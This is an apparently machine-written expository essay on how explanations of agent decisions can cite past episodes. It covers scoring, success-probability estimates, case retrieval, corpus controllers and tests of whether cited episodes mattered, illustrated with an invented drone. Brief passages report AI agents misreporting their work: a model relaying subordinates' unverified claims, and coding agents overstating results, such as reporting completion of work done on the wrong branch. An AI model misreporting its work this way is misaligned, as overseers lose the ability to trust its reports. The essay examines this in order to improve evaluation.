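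A second agent acting as supervisor helps only if it examines the evidence itself. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges its model Opus 5 can pass on claims from subordinate agents without verifying them. Self-scoring would be especially damaging for E. A drone that cannot detect a cracked rotor arm would record every landing with that damage as safe, and an operator who saw 40 of these records would mistake one repeated error for 40 separate pieces of evidence.

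Chen and colleagues separated the scorer from the agent. In 164 simulated cases, a visitor asked a robot for guidance around places such as a car showroom. When each episode ended, the software sealed a record of the dialogue, the agent's decisions and commands, the robot's path, and the final state. A rule-based program that was not given the agent's identity then checked whether the robot had reached the right places in the right order and given the required final answer. A language model separately judged whether the robot's replies were relevant, clear and supported by the evidence. An episode counted as a joint success only if it passed both checks.

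Two rules in this design apply to any archive. The simulator's record takes precedence over the agent's report, and a receipt for a command does not count as completion of the task. The second rule matters for physical robots because a robot can get stuck even after its controller accepts the command "move forward". However, the same team built the agent and the evaluation, and lists checking the language-model judge against human judgements as future work.

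### From episodes to a probability of success

Once episodes have scores, the simplest summary is how often each action led to success. *Explainable robotic systems* (Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues, 2020) uses this to explain the actions of a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns from rewards by trial and error. Such an agent usually keeps a learned estimate of future reward, called a Q-value, for each action in each state. "I went left because the Q-value is −0.181" means nothing to most people, but they can understand "because that has a 73.6% probability of reaching the goal".

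In the main test, a simulated robot starts in room 0 and must reach a table in room 5. It can go left, go right or stay. The four rooms in between have exits, and taking an exit ends the episode in failure.

1. At the start of each episode, the program creates an empty list.
2. Each time the robot takes action a in state s, the program adds the pair (s, a) to the list and adds 1 to the counter Tₜ(s, a).
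3. The robot updates its Q-values and continues until it reaches the table or leaves through an exit.
4. If it reached the table, the program goes through the list and adds 1 to the counter Tₛ(s, a) for every entry.
5. The program computes Pₛ(s, a) = Tₛ(s, a) / Tₜ(s, a).

The algorithm counts Tₜ, the total number of transitions, and Tₛ, the number in a success sequence, separately for each state and action. The paper's description of them in the text could suggest one pair of totals for the whole archive. Both count visits, so an action that the robot repeats within an episode counts more than once.

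Three invented episodes show the difference. In the first, the robot stays in room 0 twice, then goes right and eventually reaches the table. In the second, it stays once, then goes left and leaves through an exit. In the third, it goes right immediately and reaches the table. For staying in room 0, Tₜ is 3 and Tₛ is 2, so Pₛ is 0.67. But the robot stayed in only two episodes and succeeded in one of them, a rate of 0.50. Someone who reads "67% probability of success" as a share of past episodes would be misled. In the drone example, each flight has one decision to turn back or carry on, so both ways of counting give the same result.

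Pₛ also depends on everything the robot did after the action. The two routes to the table are symmetric, so neither is better. But after 50 episodes, the average probabilities were 48.09% for left and 70.46% for right, because the robots had by chance practised the right-hand route more. In another version of the task, where 10% of moves could go astray, left had the higher average, at 68.99% compared with 51.02% for right. After 300 episodes, the figures converged in both versions. An early explanation that right "had the biggest probability" would have described the robot's experience accurately, but it would not have shown that the right-hand route was better. The count also mixes the robot's clumsy first episodes with its competent last ones, which is one reason to store the agent's version with every episode.

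### Two cheaper estimates

Cruz and colleagues estimate the memory requirement to be on the order of s × a × l × n, for s states, a actions per state, episodes of average length l, and n episodes. The algorithm as printed needs less memory because it empties the list at the start of each episode and keeps only the counters. But this leaves no past episodes to look up, so a system that grounds its explanations in episodes has to store them.

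One cheaper variant learns the probability in parallel with the Q-values. After each step the program updates a table by

P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α[φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)],

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, α is the learning rate, and φ is 1 if the task has just been completed and 0 otherwise. Memory stays fixed at one number for each state and action.

The other variant estimates the probability from the Q-value and needs no extra memory. If R is the reward for finishing and each step discounts it by a factor γ, then Q is roughly R × γⁿ for a goal n steps away. The estimate is

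P ≈ (1 − σ) × (½ log₁₀(Q/R) + 1),

cut off at 0 and 1, where σ is the chance that a move goes astray. With R = 1 and σ = 0, a Q-value of 0.621 gives 89.7%.

Cruz and colleagues chose this curve because it fitted the results of the other two methods, and it does not follow from the definition of a probability. Because of the discount, the estimated probability of success falls as the goal gets further away, even if the risk of failure stays the same. With their γ of 0.9, an action that is certain to succeed in ten steps has a Q-value of about 0.35, which the formula converts to a 77% probability of success.

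They compared both variants with the memory-based figures for the three actions in room 0. As a control, they added random noise to the memory-based figures. The last column of the table covers room 1 in the version with stray moves. Going left from that room normally takes the robot out through an exit.

| Method | Extra memory | Mean squared error, no stray moves | Mean squared error, 10% stray moves | Estimate for the bad move |
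|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-based | Grows with every episode | Baseline | Baseline | 4.76% |
| Learned in parallel | One table | 0.0110–0.0178 | 0.0153–0.0171 | 14.60% |
| From Q-values | None | 0.0065–0.0095 | 0.0045–0.0068 | 22.67% |
| Noisy control | – | 0.0187–0.0245 | 0.0166–0.0271 | – |

An error of 0.0171 corresponds to a typical gap of 13 percentage points, and for one action the error was slightly worse than the control's. The Q-value estimates were closer in room 0, with gaps of about 7 to 10 points. For the bad move, though, they were nearly five times the baseline, and an operator most needs an accurate figure when an action is likely to fail. The baseline is also inexact because it averages over all of training. The learned table gives more weight to recent episodes, so it may differ from the baseline partly because it tracks the current agent better. Freezing the agent and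 running new episodes would show whether it does.

In a third task, a robot arm sorted objects by sight, and only the Q-value estimate was practical. It gave 59% for grabbing an object and 38% for moving left. Nobody could check these numbers because there was no count of episodes to compare them with.

In every variant, the robot chooses actions by their Q-values. The counted and learned probabilities come from recorded outcomes but play no part in the choice. The Q-value estimate rescales the Q-value that guided the choice, but it is the furthest removed from recorded outcomes.

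### What people thought of the probabilities

Cruz, Young and colleagues later asked people to rate these explanations in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022). They recruited 228 people online and analysed responses from 183, excluding those who finished in under five minutes. Participants saw a robot before and after each of eight actions in four scenarios. For each action, they read an explanation citing either a Q-value or a probability of success, chosen at random, and rated its usefulness from 0 to 10.

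The 84 participants who reported little knowledge of machine learning gave the Q-value explanations an average of 1.94 and the probability explanations 7.56. The 22 who considered themselves experts gave them 7.33 and 8.36, respectively. Non-experts also somewhat preferred explanations that compared the action with an alternative (7.88) to ones that gave a single probability (7.25). This favours showing the outcomes of both options, as E does.

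The study supports only the narrow claim that people without technical knowledge find a percentage more useful than a Q-value. Participants did not use the explanations to predict or supervise anything, and the researchers did not evaluate trust. Their significance tests compared each average with the midpoint of the scale instead of comparing the two kinds of explanation, although the gap among non-experts is too large for this to matter much. The study also had no control with wrong percentages, so an invented 73.6% might have scored as well as a real one.

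### How a scored archive can mislead

Independent scoring does not help if the definition of success is too narrow. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 235 of the false claims it classified (69.3%) overstated what the agent had accomplished. In one case, the agent's changes passed 225 tests and it reported that it was done, but the work was on a different branch from the one used for the requested change. The tests were independent of the agent and their results were correct, but they did not check whether the work was on the right branch.

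A robot case from Chen and colleagues shows the same problem. A visitor told the robot to stop and wait on its way to an entrance. The baseline agent carried on to the entrance, and the rule-based program passed the episode because the robot had reached every target. Only the separate judgement of the robot's service failed the episode. In the invented drone case, "ended safely" does not record whether anyone inspected the leg. A drone that always turned back would have an excellent safety record but be useless. E should give safety and completion separately, because a single score hides the trade-off between them.

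Some harm appears only after the episode ends. In another of the coding cases, an agent had to give new, rebuilt and recovered database tables the same indexes. Two tests passed, but under certain conditions the code stopped before ensuring the indexes existed, a fault that might surface only when someone recovered a table. Similarly, a hypothetical drone could strain its battery, land safely and fail three flights later. Evaluators should therefore date each score and record later findings beside it without replacing it. They should also follow both groups of flights for the same length of time, since damage from yesterday's flights has had little time to show.

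Failed runs are more likely than successful ones to be missing from the archive. A drone that crashes out of radio range, for example, may never upload its log. Suppose the archive holds 20 flights that carried on, 9 of which ended safely, and five more carried on but vanished. The recorded success rate is 45%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 36% (9 of 25) if all five were lost to 56% (14 of 25) if all five landed safely. The team can detect such gaps by registering every flight before take-off, and can then report this range. Chen and colleagues' evaluation similarly keeps the share of valid runs and the share with enough evidence separate from the success rate, so that missing evidence is not mistaken for success.

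### What 20 flights can show

In the invented archive, 18 of the 20 flights that turned back ended safely (90%), as did 9 of the 20 that carried on (45%). With so few flights, each percentage needs an interval. The usual formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0.77 to 1.03 for the flights that turned back, but a probability cannot exceed 1. If all 20 had ended safely, the formula would give an interval containing only 1, which would imply that failure was impossible.

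The Wilson interval avoids both faults. It keeps every possible true rate θ for which the observed proportion p lies within z standard errors, and it computes the standard error from θ instead of p. As *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows, this leads to a quadratic equation in θ, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With p = 0.90 and n = 20, the formula becomes (0.996 ± 0.163)/1.192, or about 0.70 to 0.97. With p = 0.45 and the same n, it gives about 0.26 to 0.66. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared methods on small samples and found that the Wilson interval and the similar Jeffreys interval performed best for yes-or-no outcomes.

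The two drone intervals do not overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If the compared flights were not alike, the difference could still arise because the drone carried on in worse weather. The interval also does not show that a stated 90% will hold for future flights, because only the outcomes of those flights can test that.

Smaller groups of trials support much weaker conclusions. When Chen and colleagues tried their agent on a physical robot, it walked forward correctly in 10 of 10 trials (Wilson interval 0.72 to 1.00) and found a person by clothing colour in 5 of 10 (0.24 to 0.76). Even the perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of more than one in four.

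The formula also assumes that the episodes are independent. *VoLo* (2026) applies it to 42 trials of a real robot, three on each of 14 tasks. If a robot tends to succeed or fail at a task consistently, three trials of it provide less information than trials of three different tasks would, and the interval is too narrow.

Flights on the same afternoon share their weather, their battery and often their pilot. Suppose each group of 20 invented flights came from four afternoons with five flights each, and the outcomes within an afternoon had a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction divides the number of flights by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5, which gives the equivalent of 6.7 independent flights per group. The intervals widen to about 0.52 to 0.99 for turning back and 0.17 to 0.77 for carrying on, so they now overlap. The percentages in E would be the same whether or not the outcomes were correlated,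 so E should also include the number of separate days its flights come from.

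## Choosing the episodes that an explanation cites

In the invented drone case, a program chooses the 40 flights in E from a much larger archive. A different choice could have produced a list that favoured carrying on, even with every record in it accurate. Most such programs compare the present situation with each stored one and choose the most similar.

### How similarity picks the cases

Retrieval by similarity needs a description of each situation, a way to compare two descriptions, and a rule for how many cases to take. Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli (2025), in *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents*, define a case as c = (P, S, O, M), where P is the problem, S the solution, O the outcome, and M background data such as the date and conditions. The similarity between a new problem q and a stored problem Pᵢ is a weighted sum over features,

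sim(q, Pᵢ) = Σⱼ wⱼ · simⱼ(qⱼ, pᵢⱼ),

and the program retrieves every case whose similarity reaches a threshold τ.

The weights can determine what an operator reads. In the invented example, the drone has 38% battery in a wind of 9 m/s. Suppose the similarity on each feature is 1 minus the difference divided by the feature's range, which is 100 points for battery and 20 m/s for wind.

| | Flight A | Flight B |
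|---|---|---|
| Battery and wind | 40%, 5 m/s | 50%, 9 m/s |
| Outcome of carrying on | Landed safely | Crashed |
| Similarity with equal weights | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Similarity with 0.8 on battery, 0.2 on wind | 0.94 | 0.90 |

With τ at 0.92, equal weights retrieve only the crash, and the battery-heavy weights retrieve only the safe landing. Neither set of weights is obviously wrong, and a reader who sees one flight can't tell that the other was nearly retrieved instead.

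The description should contain only what the drone had observed when it made its decision. If it includes a gust that arrived a minute later, the program will retrieve flights that resemble the later events rather than the situation the drone faced.

When situations are written as text, programs usually compare their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from the text. The cosine similarity of two situations' embeddings, E(q)·E(P) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(P)‖), depends on the angle between them and not on their magnitudes, so it is a poor choice for comparing raw sensor readings. For example, the battery and wind readings (38, 9) and (76, 18) get the maximum score of 1, although the second drone has twice the battery and faces twice the wind.

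Similar descriptions may lead to quite different actions. In *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science*, Stocker (2026) examined 108 retrievals by an agent that writes data-analysis programs. Mean similarity was 0.882 for the embeddings but only 0.305 for the code.

Agents differ in how many past cases they retrieve. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that retrieves four to query health records, one that retrieves three to classify network attacks, and one that retrieves a single case to plan a car's path. A single case is quick to read, but its outcome may have been luck. Forty cases allow a comparison of rates, but they include flights that are less similar to the current one. Retrieving a fixed number also returns that many cases however dissimilar they are, whereas a similarity threshold can return none.

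### Case-based reasoning in language-model agents

Case-based reasoning is the practice of solving a new problem by adapting solutions to similar old ones. It took shape in artificial intelligence in the 1980s, and Hatalis and colleagues give the standard cycle, which Aamodt and Plaza set out in 1994:

1. Retrieve similar cases.
2. Reuse their solutions.
3. Revise the result to fit the new problem.
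4. Retain the new case for later.

A hypothetical drone that worked this way would retrieve past flights with a weak battery in rising wind, reuse the decision to turn back, revise it by picking a closer landing site, and store the new flight once someone had scored it. In a language-model agent, the retrieved cases usually go into the prompt, and the model reuses and revises them when it generates its next action.

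The cases an agent stores affect how well it works. Xiong and colleagues started their three agents with a small set of cases and compared several rules for adding more. The health-records agent answered 16.9% of queries correctly with the original 100 cases, 13.0% when it stored every run, and 38.9% when it stored only runs whose results matched the known answer. The driving agent's success rates under the same three conditions were 40.5%, 32.5% and 50.9%. When a language model judged which driving runs to store, the success rate was 37.0%, worse than adding nothing. Agents tend to copy the cases they retrieve, so a stored mistake leads to new mistakes, which then enter the memory too.

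An archive built this way is a poor source for explanations because it contains no failures. If the invented drone's archive kept only safe flights, it would show 18 safe flights out of 18 for turning back and 9 out of 9 for carrying on. The agent can use a filtered copy, but the program that compiles E has to search the complete archive.

Some agents store lessons from past cases instead of the cases themselves. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that converts past tasks into background knowledge, behavioural rules and reusable skills. For instance, a failed format check becomes a rule to recheck field formats. Such a rule may help the agent, but an operator can't check it against an outcome unless the program also stores a link to the runs it came from.

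Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, argue against storing lessons, because a wrong rule shapes later runs and the agent may derive the same rule from those runs even after someone deletes the original. Their design stores only the runs and their outcomes. For each task, it either shows the agent the retrieved runs directly or writes temporary guidance from them, which it discards afterwards. With one language model on household tasks, this agent succeeded 54.7% of the time, compared with 41.6% for one that retrieved only raw runs, 42.7% for one that retrieved only stored lessons, and 33.3% for one that used both. It did not have the highest success rate with every model and benchmark. Discarding the guidance also makes the agent's decisions harder to explain later, so a team using this design would need to log the guidance first.

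Using a language model to compare cases is also risky when many features matter. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) reports that, in tests on synthetic credit-card applications, language models could reason from cases with a few relevant factors but had difficulty as the number grew. A fixed formula doesn't have this problem, and anyone can rerun it.

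### Deciding from cases and finding cases afterwards

The same 40 flights can be the basis of a decision if the agent retrieves them before it acts, or a post-hoc rationale if a program retrieves them afterwards.

A log can sometimes show that the episodes an explanation cites did not cause the decision. If the drone turned at 14:02:07 and retrieved the 40 cited flights at 14:02:09, those flights did not cause the turn. If it retrieved them at 14:02:05, they were available before the turn but may not have influenced it. Stocker found retrieved cases that closely matched the task, but says that showing the agent reused them would take controlled experiments, such as running it again without them.

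Xiong and colleagues offer more general evidence that agents follow what they retrieve. The more closely a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. But they plotted running averages over a growing memory, and two quantities that both change as the memory grows will correlate whether or not one affects the other at a given step. Their finding that stored mistakes hurt performance is better evidence, because they changed the contents of the memory and performance changed with them.

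### A controller that decides through a corpus of examples

*Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Hüyük and colleagues, 2023) is the most explicit attempt to base decisions on stored cases. Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent only on a fixed set of logged experience. The paper's controller estimates the value of each possible action from a few examples in those logs.

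1. A neural network learns to predict the outcome value v from an observation, an action and the preceding history. Its last step is linear, so v = l(b), where b is the list of numbers just before that step. Sun and colleagues call b the belief.
2. At each decision, the controller samples candidate actions at random, usually 100.
3. For each candidate it computes the belief bₜ and finds stored examples whose weighted average reproduces it: bₜ = Σ wᶜbᶜ, with weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1.
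4. It applies the same weights to the examples' outcomes, which gives the estimate v̂(a) = Σ wᶜvᶜ.
5. It discards candidates that the examples reproduce badly and takes the remaining one with the highest estimate.

In an invented example where battery level is the only feature, two earlier flights carried on, one at 30% battery, which crashed (v = 0), and one at 50%, which landed safely (v = 1). The current battery level of 38% equals 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 50, so the estimated value of carrying on is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.4. The operator can see both flights and the weight given to each.

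At 20% battery no such average exists, because every mixture of the two flights lies between 30% and 50%. The set of all such averages of the stored examples is their convex hull. For a situation outside the hull, the controller uses the nearest point in it. The distance to that point, here 10 percentage points, is the residual r, which measures how far the controller is extrapolating. Sun and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the estimate is at most r times a constant that depends on l. This bound applies to the difference between two of the network's own predictions, so the network can still value a kind of situation wrongly when r is zero.

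If the belief bₜ contains d numbers, at most d + 1 examples are enough, and the controller looks for the set that encloses bₜ most tightly. An exact search would take too long, so the controller searches only among the nearest neighbours of bₜ, using about twice as many as it needs.

### What the experiments found

Sun and colleagues compared the controller with one that averages the nearest neighbours and with three methods that cite no examples: imitation of the logged actions, a learned value function, and planning with a learned model of the environment. The table gives the mean total reward, where higher is better.

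| Method | Pendulum, 100,000 steps | Pendulum, 600,000 steps | Lunar lander, 0.1M | Lunar lander, 1M | Two-legged walker, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus controller | −1.4 | −0.6 | 100.8 | 253.7 | −90.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | −849.5 | −645.7 | −86.1 | −31.5 | −109.7 |
| Imitation | −422.8 | −126.7 | −130.2 | 54.5 | 208.7 |
| Value function | −4.1 | −15.3 | 92.0 | 254.6 | 18.5 |
| Planning | −1.5 | −1.4 | −31.4 | −96.2 | −96.8 |

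On the pendulum and the lander, the controller roughly matched the best of the other methods while citing its examples. Small leads mean little here, since the controller beat the value function by about 9 on the smaller lander dataset, where its own score varied by ±174.5 between runs.

In the pendulum task, half of the logged steps came from an ordinary pendulum and half from one that reversed every push, so the same action in the same position had opposite effects. The controller had to infer from recent history which system it was in and choose examples from that one. Averaging neighbours did very badly, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the failure came from mixing the two systems.

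The controller performed much worse when it extrapolated. On the medium-sized pendulum dataset, it scored −1.25 when it considered only the 50% of candidate actions with the smallest residuals, −503 with 90%, and −853 with all of them. The score also depended on the number of neighbours used to build the hull. It was −510 with 10 neighbours, −1.25 with 20, and −2.06 with 100.

Another experiment used a maze with two gates. The logs held 250 routes from each of four experts, none of whom had made the whole journey, so the controller had to join one expert's route to another's. Plots of the cited examples show whose routes the controller was using at each point. Sun and colleagues then copied or removed records of one expert who used the upper gate. With the original logs, 42 of 100 runs went through the upper gate and 50 through the lower. With three copies of that expert's records, 69 went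 through the upper gate and 28 through the lower, and with a quarter of the records, 17 went through the upper and 75 through the lower. The success rate stayed between 92% and 97%. They present this as a way to adjust the controller, but it also shows that duplicate records can change both a decision and its citations without adding any information about which route is better.

A variant tested on hospital records of more than 6,000 patients predicted whether clinicians would use an oxygen device. Its accuracy was close to that of a neural network. The records contain no rewards, so the cited patients show what clinicians did but not whether it worked.

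### Limits of the corpus controller

Random sampling of actions failed on the walker, which has four action dimensions. Sun and colleagues then had the imitation network propose actions and the controller choose among them, and the score rose to 277.0, above the network's own 208.7, though with wide variation. The examples helped to pick the action, so describing this use as post-hoc interpretation, as Sun and colleagues do, understates their role. The examples can explain why the controller preferred one proposal to another, but not why the network made those proposals.

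The original version has a similar gap. The network learned which situations count as alike from the entire dataset, so uncited episodes influenced which ones were cited, and the numbers in the belief have no names that an operator could check. Someone who asked why a calm-weather flight was cited could be told only that the network placed it nearby. None of the experiments had people use the citations, so "accountability" here means that the examples are traceable. Speed is also a constraint, since the search could take up to 10 seconds per step with 100 candidate actions.

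In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) later applied the idea to language models. They explain a bad response by finding the training comparisons that led to it. They note that nearest neighbours alone can be imprecise when even the closest example is far away, while many different weighted averages may fit equally well. Their program therefore ranks the training examples by distance and adds them one at a time until a weighted average reproduces the response. The explanation is made after the fact, since the model does not look anything up when it answers. To check the explanations, they reduced the influence of the identified examples and found that the new responses beat the old ones in 69% to 81% of comparisons, as scored by reward models and GPT-4.

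### How a list of true episodes can mislead

The simplest fault is to cite only successes. Sun and colleagues open with a cancer treatment that doctors justify by its success in earlier, similar patients. Those successes are weak evidence unless we also know how many similar patients the treatment failed. Their second example, whether to give a patient a ventilator, is better because it compares the consequences of using one with those of not using one. Language-model agents may be prone to citing only successes, because they have a strong tendency to follow successful runs, according to the survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026). This tendency can lead them into error when the context changes slightly.

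Sometimes the archive has no case of the rejected action. If the hypothetical drone had always turned back below 40% battery, the archive would contain no flight that carried on at 38%. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the central danger of learning from fixed data: the agent must estimate the consequences of actions it has never seen. A list of 20 safe returns would not show whether carrying on was any less safe, even though it would look like strong support for turning back. Simulated flights could fill the gap if E labels them as simulated.

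The case being explained can also lie outside the range of the record. A program that always returns 40 flights will return 40 for a drone in a snowstorm, even if every flight in the archive took place in summer. Sun and colleagues' residual can detect such cases. When they added random noise to the walker's actions from the 500th step on, the residual rose clearly above its normal range as the reward fell. However, their main tests use a relative threshold that keeps the best-supported half of the candidate actions, so some action always passes, even if none has good support.

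Confounding is the hardest fault to notice. It occurs when something other than the action affects the outcomes and also differs between the groups. In the invented archive, for example, the drone's controller, the software that flies it, changed partway through the record.

| Controller | Turned back, ended safely | Carried on, ended safely |
|---|---|---|
| Old | No flights | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Current | 18 of 20 (90%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |
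| Both | 18 of 20 (90%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |

Among flights with the current controller, the gap shrinks from 45 percentage points to 2.5. Most of the apparent danger of carrying on came from flights with the old controller. Nobody can tell whether turning back would have helped those flights, because none of them turned back.

The matched figures do not prove that carrying on is safe either. With seven successes in only eight flights, the 95% Wilson interval is 0.53 to 0.98, and one more failure would have lowered the rate to 75%. The current controller may also carry on only when the forecast is good, in which case its record comes from easy flights. If the archive includes the forecast, the program can match on it. If not, no method of selecting flights from this archive can remove this bias, and E should present the rates as what happened to each group, without claiming that the choice caused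 the difference.

### Rules for citation

The retrieval rule should be fixed before anyone sees which flights it returns. It consists of the features, their weights, the distance formula, the number of cases and the threshold, and it belongs in the same dated file as the claim that E will have to meet. The program applies the rule separately to each option the drone considered, so that it searches as thoroughly for flights that carried on as for flights that turned back. It should count duplicate records once. If the drone itself decides from retrieved flights, E should list those flights and put any that a program added later under a separate heading.

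The explanation must also cite counterexamples. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes explanations that pair prototypes, or typical examples, with "criticisms", which are examples that the prototypes represent badly. For the drone, the counterexamples are the two flights that turned back and ended badly and the seven that carried on safely with the current controller. A reader with little time should see these nine before the flights that support the decision. Sun and colleagues found a similar benefit in the hospital data. For an unusual patient, their method could select examples of both treatments, a sign that the case was doubtful, while the nearest neighbours might all have received the same treatment.

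Every cited flight should match the current agent in whatever affects the outcome. Requiring the same release number would exclude every archived flight after each update, even one that changed only the camera software. A more workable rule treats two releases as the same version if their decision and flight-control software is identical. The team should group releases without looking at the outcomes. Gradually discounting old flights is a weaker remedy, because a flight made the day before a controller change is recent but still misleading. Wang and colleagues use this kind of discounting when their agent chooses how to use its experience, multiplying each past result by its similarity and by a factor that shrinks with age.

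The program should abstain when no case is close enough. To set the limit, the team can measure the distance from each flight in the archive to its nearest neighbour on a different day, and use, say, the distance that covers 95% of flights. The program should apply this limit to each option separately. In a snowstorm, E might contain only the statement that the archive has no comparable flight for either choice, so the operator learns that the drone is acting without precedent. The team also has to report how often the program abstains, because a program that abstains in every difficult situation will score well on the easy ones that remain.

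Under these rules, the invented E shrinks from 40 flights to 28, all with the current controller. Of these, 20 turned back and 8 carried on. The 12 older flights can stay in an appendix with their software version marked. The new E gives the operator hardly any safety reason to prefer turning back, and it may even be a reason to override, since a drone that turns back leaves the leg uninspected.

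## Testing whether the cited grounds affected the decision

In the invented drone case, a past flight can be connected with the turn in three ways: it may resemble the present situation, the drone may have consulted it before turning, or the drone may have learned from it during training. Resemblance is the weakest claim, and anyone can check it by recomputing the similarity score. An evaluator can test whether a consulted flight affected the turn by editing its record and rerunning the decision. To test whether the drone learned from a flight, the evaluator trains another copy of the drone without it and compares how the two behave.

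A flight can also affect the decision by both routes. If the drone trained on a flight and later retrieved it, editing the retrieved record doesn't remove the effect of training, which may still make the drone turn back. E should therefore label each flight as retrieved, used in training, or only similar.

### Editing an episode and rerunning the decision

Suppose the invented drone retrieves all 40 flights before it decides. E cites the 28 flown with the current controller as the grounds for the turn and leaves the 12 older ones in an appendix. The test has five steps:

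1. Save everything the drone had when it decided, including its sensor readings, the retrieved flights in order, and its software settings.
2. Rerun the decision many times without changes, because an agent that samples its output can choose differently each time.
3. Edit one cited flight in a copy of the input and rerun the decision equally often.
4. Make the same edit to a flight that the drone retrieved but E does not cite, and rerun again.
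5. Compare how much each edit changed the share of reruns in which the drone turns back.

The evaluator can remove the flight, replace it with an unrelated one of the same length, or reverse its outcome. Removal shortens the input and shifts everything after the flight, which can alter a language model's output by itself. Replacement keeps the length but changes the conditions along with the outcome. Reversal changes only how the flight ended, so it is the most direct test of whether the drone turned because of past outcomes. The evaluator has to change every field that reveals the outcome, since a record with a smooth landing track and the label "crashed" might affect the drone just by being inconsistent.

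In an invented example, the drone turns back in 164 of 200 unedited reruns (82%). E cites one earlier flight that carried on and ended badly. When the evaluator changes that ending to a safe landing, the drone turns back in 122 of 200 reruns (61%). When the evaluator makes the same edit to an older, uncited flight, it turns back in 158 of 200 (79%). The difference between the two edits is 18 percentage points (95% interval about 9 to 27), so the cited flight affected the decision more than the uncited one.

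These reruns all start from one saved situation. To make a claim about E's citations in general, the evaluator has to repeat the test in many situations. The sample size is then the number of situations, regardless of how many times each one is rerun.

### Whether language-model agents use the experience they retrieve

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, ran tests of this kind on four designs for agents that reuse past experience, with at least ten language models. The stored experience included full records of successful runs and short lessons condensed from experience. They emptied the records, shuffled their steps, or swapped them for records of unrelated tasks. They also emptied the lessons, garbled them, swapped them for irrelevant ones, or replaced them with meaningless symbols.

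On most tasks, agents succeeded much less often when the raw records were missing, empty or irrelevant, but changing the lessons usually made little difference. One design supplied only lessons, so the researchers could check whether raw records had been masking the lessons' effect. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, but garbling them or replacing them with symbols had almost no effect. The presence of some text seems to have helped the agent more than its content did, much as placebo explanations can affect people. An explanation that cited one of these lessons would therefore cite text the agent had received but whose content it had hardly used.

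This conclusion depends on the measure. Zhao and colleagues define faithfulness by whether behaviour changes, but they mainly report success rates, which can stay the same even when an agent acts differently. Effects can also cancel out across runs. They found cases in which the agent succeeded without the lessons and failed with them, and they attributed many of these failures to the lessons distracting the agent from its goal. Unless chance explains those failures, the lessons did affect the agent. None of the edits reversed the outcome of a stored run, so the experiments do not show whether agents take account of how past runs ended.

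In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent material from an agent's earlier fix of a related bug, then counted how many of the file and function names in that material the coding agent used. It used 27% of the names in the full record of the related run, 46% in a summary of it, and 69% in a short document organised by stages of the work. With an unrelated summary, the figure was 3.4%. The count excluded names that the agent had also used without the material, but the researchers still treat it as evidence of presence, not of causal use.

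The agent fixed 23 of 99 bugs without the material, 23 with the summary of the related run, and 24 with the full record. The full record barely changed the number of bugs fixed, but it shortened the average run from about 70 turns to 50, and the number of patches that could not be applied rose from 7 to 11. When the agent picked a record itself, usually not the labelled match, runs averaged 66 turns. This suggests that the related record's content mattered as well as its length, although each of these conditions had only one run per bug.

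An evaluator of E should therefore measure the decision that E explains. For the invented drone, this means measuring how often it turns back rather than how often its flights end safely.

### Redundant evidence and null results

Suppose that on ten of the older flights the invented drone carried on and the flight ended badly. Reversing the outcome of one of them lowered the rate of turning back by only 3 points, but the other nine still showed that carrying on had ended badly. If the evaluator reversed all ten and the rate fell to 40%, the older flights would have had a large joint effect that no single edit had revealed. E would then omit much of what influenced the drone's decision, even though the 28 flights it cites also had an effect.

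Suppose a drone follows a simpler rule and turns back whenever it retrieves at least one flight that carried on and crashed. If it retrieves two, removing either one changes nothing, so each gets a score of zero, but removing both reverses the decision. The evaluator can catch this by editing groups of flights that support the same conclusion. The evaluator can also start with no flights and add them one at a time, in many different orders. The first crash added triggers the turn, so each crash gets half the credit on average.

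The duplicate evidence may also lie outside the archive. Zhao and colleagues tested one agent on two sets of 100 questions that required combining several facts. With its stored experience intact, it answered 62 of the first set and 48 of the second correctly. After the various edits to that experience, it answered 63 to 65 of the first set and 43 to 47 of the second, differences that could be due to chance. They suggest that the model's existing knowledge was enough to answer the questions without the records. Similarly, editing a flight record might not change a drone's decision to turn if a wind warning from its sensors was enough to cause it.

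A null result for one flight supports only the claim that the drone would have decided much the same in this situation without that flight. The drone may still have used the flight, and the flight might have affected the decision if others had been missing.

### Finding the responsible step within a run

The grounds for an action may also come from earlier in the same run. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 1,351 runs by language-model agents. For each run, they chose one action to explain and labelled one earlier component, such as a user's request, a tool's output or a stored memory, as the action's primary cause. They then tested whether two simple methods ranked that component first.

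Incremental attribution reveals the run piece by piece and measures how much each piece raises the probability that a language model gives to the action y:

sᵢ = log p(y | c₁, …, cᵢ) − log p(y | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁).

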